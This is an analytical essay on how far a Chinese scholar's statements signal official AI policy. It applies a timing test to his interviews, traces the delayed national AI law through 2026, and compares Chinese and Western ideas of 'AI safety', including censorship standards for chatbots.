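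In his February 2025 article, Liang writes that failure to develop is the greatest insecurity. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) describes an almost identical phrase as common in party circles and notes that Zhang Linghan used it in the title of an analysis. Anyone who follows Chinese policy could have written Liang's sentence, so it is no sign that an official told him anything. He also warns of AI "spiraling out of human control". He could have praised China's approach without that warning, so it is better evidence of what worries him, but it does not identify an official who shares the worry.

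### A timing test

Dates can rule out some of these possibilities. In his 2024 paper, Sheehan distinguishes two kinds of coverage in Chinese state and party media. Forward-looking coverage prepares the political and intellectual ground for a future action, while backward-looking coverage explains to the public and party members why the authorities acted.

His main example begins in December 2016, when the founder of ByteDance told a business magazine that his news app did not need an editor-in-chief. The People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, published a rebuttal on 23 December. The following September, its website ran three articles in three days attacking recommendation algorithms. The last one called on the government to improve its regulations. The CAC and its partners issued the rules on recommendation algorithms at the end of 2021, more than four years later.

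Sheehan applies the distinction to media that the party uses to communicate its priorities. A professor has no such authority. An early article in the People's Daily may show what the party wants, while an early remark by Liang may show only what Liang wants. With that caution, the distinction can serve as a test of his statements:

1. Date the statement and find the latest official action on the same point.
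2. If the statement came after the action and adds nothing to it, treat it as an explanation. It gives no reason to change an estimate of what officials will do next.
3. If the statement came first, check whether it was specific enough to be wrong and whether many others were already saying it. A specific, unusual statement that officials later bear out is a reason to take the speaker's next one seriously.

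A statement by Liang is evidence that officials hold a view only if he would be more likely to make it when they hold that view than when they don't. When a state newspaper asks a scholar about a new initiative, the scholar will probably praise it whatever officials are planning next, so the praise is little evidence of their plans.

In the September 2025 interview, Liang was clearly explaining government policy. Premier Li Qiang unveiled the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative in New York on Tuesday 23 September, and China Daily published Liang's comments that Friday. He went through the initiative's priorities: public well-being, technological progress, industrial uses, culture and the training of skilled people. He then named three UN agreements that it fits. He treated the priorities fairly evenly. If he had dwelt on one and neglected the others, an analyst might have wondered whether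 officials had the same preference. His praise for the Global Governance Initiative on CGTN the following week follows the same pattern.

The March 2024 interview is harder to compare with official action because it did not follow a particular announcement. It can be compared with the revision of the generative AI rules. Singer and Sheehan describe how, after the CAC published its strict draft in April 2023, Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version that July reflected many of the experts' suggestions. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, signed it second, after the CAC. Singer and Sheehan treat this order as a sign of the planners' growing influence on AI policy.

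Nearly eight months later, Liang told Guo that regulation helps the industry develop. His remark fits the compromise officials had already reached, to keep the rules but make them easier to comply with. He did not say whether the rules should now become stricter or looser, so no later decision could have proved him wrong. Readers would have learned far more from a proposal to change a particular clause, made in May 2023 while the draft was open to revision.

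His comments in the same interview on losing control of AI fit this pattern less well. He made them before a party plenum called for an AI safety supervision system in July 2024 and before Xi warned the Politburo of unprecedented risks in April 2025. But a Chinese ambassador had already suggested at the UN Security Council in 2023 that officials were concerned about extreme risks, and a growing number of senior Chinese academics were raising the same danger. In the interview, Liang did not propose any institution or rule that the plenum's decision could confirm.

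### The AI law as a test of forecasts

The 2023 rules support the fourth premise, because officials accepted much of what experts had proposed. The planned national AI law shows that they can also differ for a long time.

On 6 June 2023 the State Council announced that it planned to prepare a draft AI law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023*. DigiChina's *Forum*, introducing a discussion of the first scholars' draft that August, took the announcement to mean that "more holistic legislative thinking was on the horizon". The law firm Akin Gump went further in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), reporting that the State Council would submit a draft to the legislature in 2024. Journal editors introducing Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' *人工智能法:必要性与可行性* (2024), a forum on whether an AI law was necessary and feasible, wrote that speeding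 up the legislation had become the mainstream academic view, though scholars still disagreed considerably about its aims, structure and rules.

No official draft appeared that year. In the spring of 2025 Zhou Guangquan, vice-chair of the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee, told a forum in Beijing that the legislature recognised the need for AI regulation but saw no urgent need for a comprehensive law. According to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025), he also seemed reluctant to draw on the European Union's risk-based approach. Zhou is also dean of Tsinghua's law school. If a Tsinghua colleague wanted the law sooner, readers who treat a post there as a sign of closeness to official thinking would have had to decide which of the two reflected it.

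Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) reported that the State Council did not raise the priority of an AI law in its May 2025 agenda. Delegates to the legislature kept proposing one, but Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* found no meaningful progress in the committees' year-end reports.

On 24 December 2025 Shi Jianzhong, a senior government adviser and university vice-president, called for progress on AI legislation in Legal Daily, the party's legal newspaper. *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (MLex, 2025) described the article as rekindling the debate. Official statements then became more favourable. In March 2026 Zhao Leji, who chairs the legislature's standing committee, promised more research on AI legislation (MLex, *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions*, 2026). By May the State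 Council was planning to accelerate a comprehensive law (MLex, *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*, 2026). Shi's article came before both statements, so it is a more plausible early signal of policy than anything Liang has said in English. But scholars had wanted the law for years, and Shi may simply have been repeating their request.

The categories in the official plans were a better guide to what lawmakers would pass than the scholars' hopes. In his March report, Zhao separated AI legislation, which the legislature would research, from the laws it planned to write that year. Those laws included one on public-interest lawsuits by prosecutors and one against cross-border corruption. Lawmakers adopted both on 6 November, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and ratified an agreement to establish a World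 AI Cooperation Organization. Three days earlier, Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, was still promising to speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin (2026), a Chinese news outlet, reported the promise and noted that the country still had no national AI law.

These failed forecasts do not count against Liang, who appears to have said nothing in English about the planned law. In his February 2025 article, he credits China with "a robust legal framework" and does not mention that the main statute was missing. I-AIIG's account of his April 2026 keynote mentions data security, algorithm regulation and ethical standards, but not an AI law.

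Zhang Linghan has been more explicit, and her case shows why a scholar's proposal is a poor guide to policy. In March 2024 Zhang's group published a draft law, which CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024). Only the bracketed words after the title, "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars", show that it is not an official text. Two years later, Zhang's *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) said that China's approach stands out "not for a single overarching law" but for rapid, targeted responses to problems. She may still want the law, since describing current policy doesn't mean preferring it. By July, two other legal scholars were presenting the delay as a method, which is backward-looking under the timing test. Their China Daily article, *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), said that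 China regulates individual sectors first and will move to a comprehensive law "once the necessary conditions are in place".

### The dispute over "AI safety"

Observers also disagree about whether Chinese experts and officials fear the same dangers as their counterparts abroad, but neither side relies on Liang.

One side treats what experts say at home as evidence of real concern. The Logogram essay says Chinese scientists are unlikely to be talking about AI risk mainly to reassure foreigners, because most of the statements it cites are in Chinese, on local platforms, and many come from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain. He co-wrote a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence in 2021 and signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month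 pause in training the largest models. The essay allows that some experts may speak up partly to join a global class of "farsighted technical visionaries", and says this is more likely when their interest is recent and limited.

In July 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, warned against an "imagined convergence" between Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety. He was responding to Sheehan, Singer and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who had each seen signs that the two were coming together. Singer's evidence included a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Colville compared it with standards that ten of those companies had helped to write, which the CAC released a few months later. The standards require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly,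 and list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", including undermining national unity.

Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two named none and defended the government's record, while the third suggested some but also praised official efforts. One question to three chatbots is a small test, but together with the standards it shows that a company's promise of "safety" in China can include political censorship.

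It does not show that Chinese officials are indifferent to losing control of AI. The same word can cover both concerns, and Colville accepts that some of the 31 risks match international standards. Official attention to extreme risks has also grown since he wrote. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the risks of losing control of AI and of its use in biology.

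It is less clear how much officials would give up to reduce those risks. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, called the April 2025 Politburo session a strong signal of the leadership's attention to AI development and safety, but noted that the official summary avoided mentioning generative AI or artificial general intelligence. AI Frontiers' article, from later that year, judged safety to be secondary to economic growth in Chinese policy. It also found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed earlier international commitments made in Seoul had fulfilled them.

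Liang made his best-known remarks about losing control of AI in English-language state media aimed at foreigners, so Logogram's point about domestic audiences does not apply to those remarks, though it would apply to comparable speeches in Chinese. Colville's warning matters less for the CGTN interview, where Liang described the danger as a system that people cannot understand or communicate with. It matters more for I-AIIG's summary of his 2026 keynote, which does not define "safety". The word there could mean protection from runaway AI, cyberattacks or forbidden political content.
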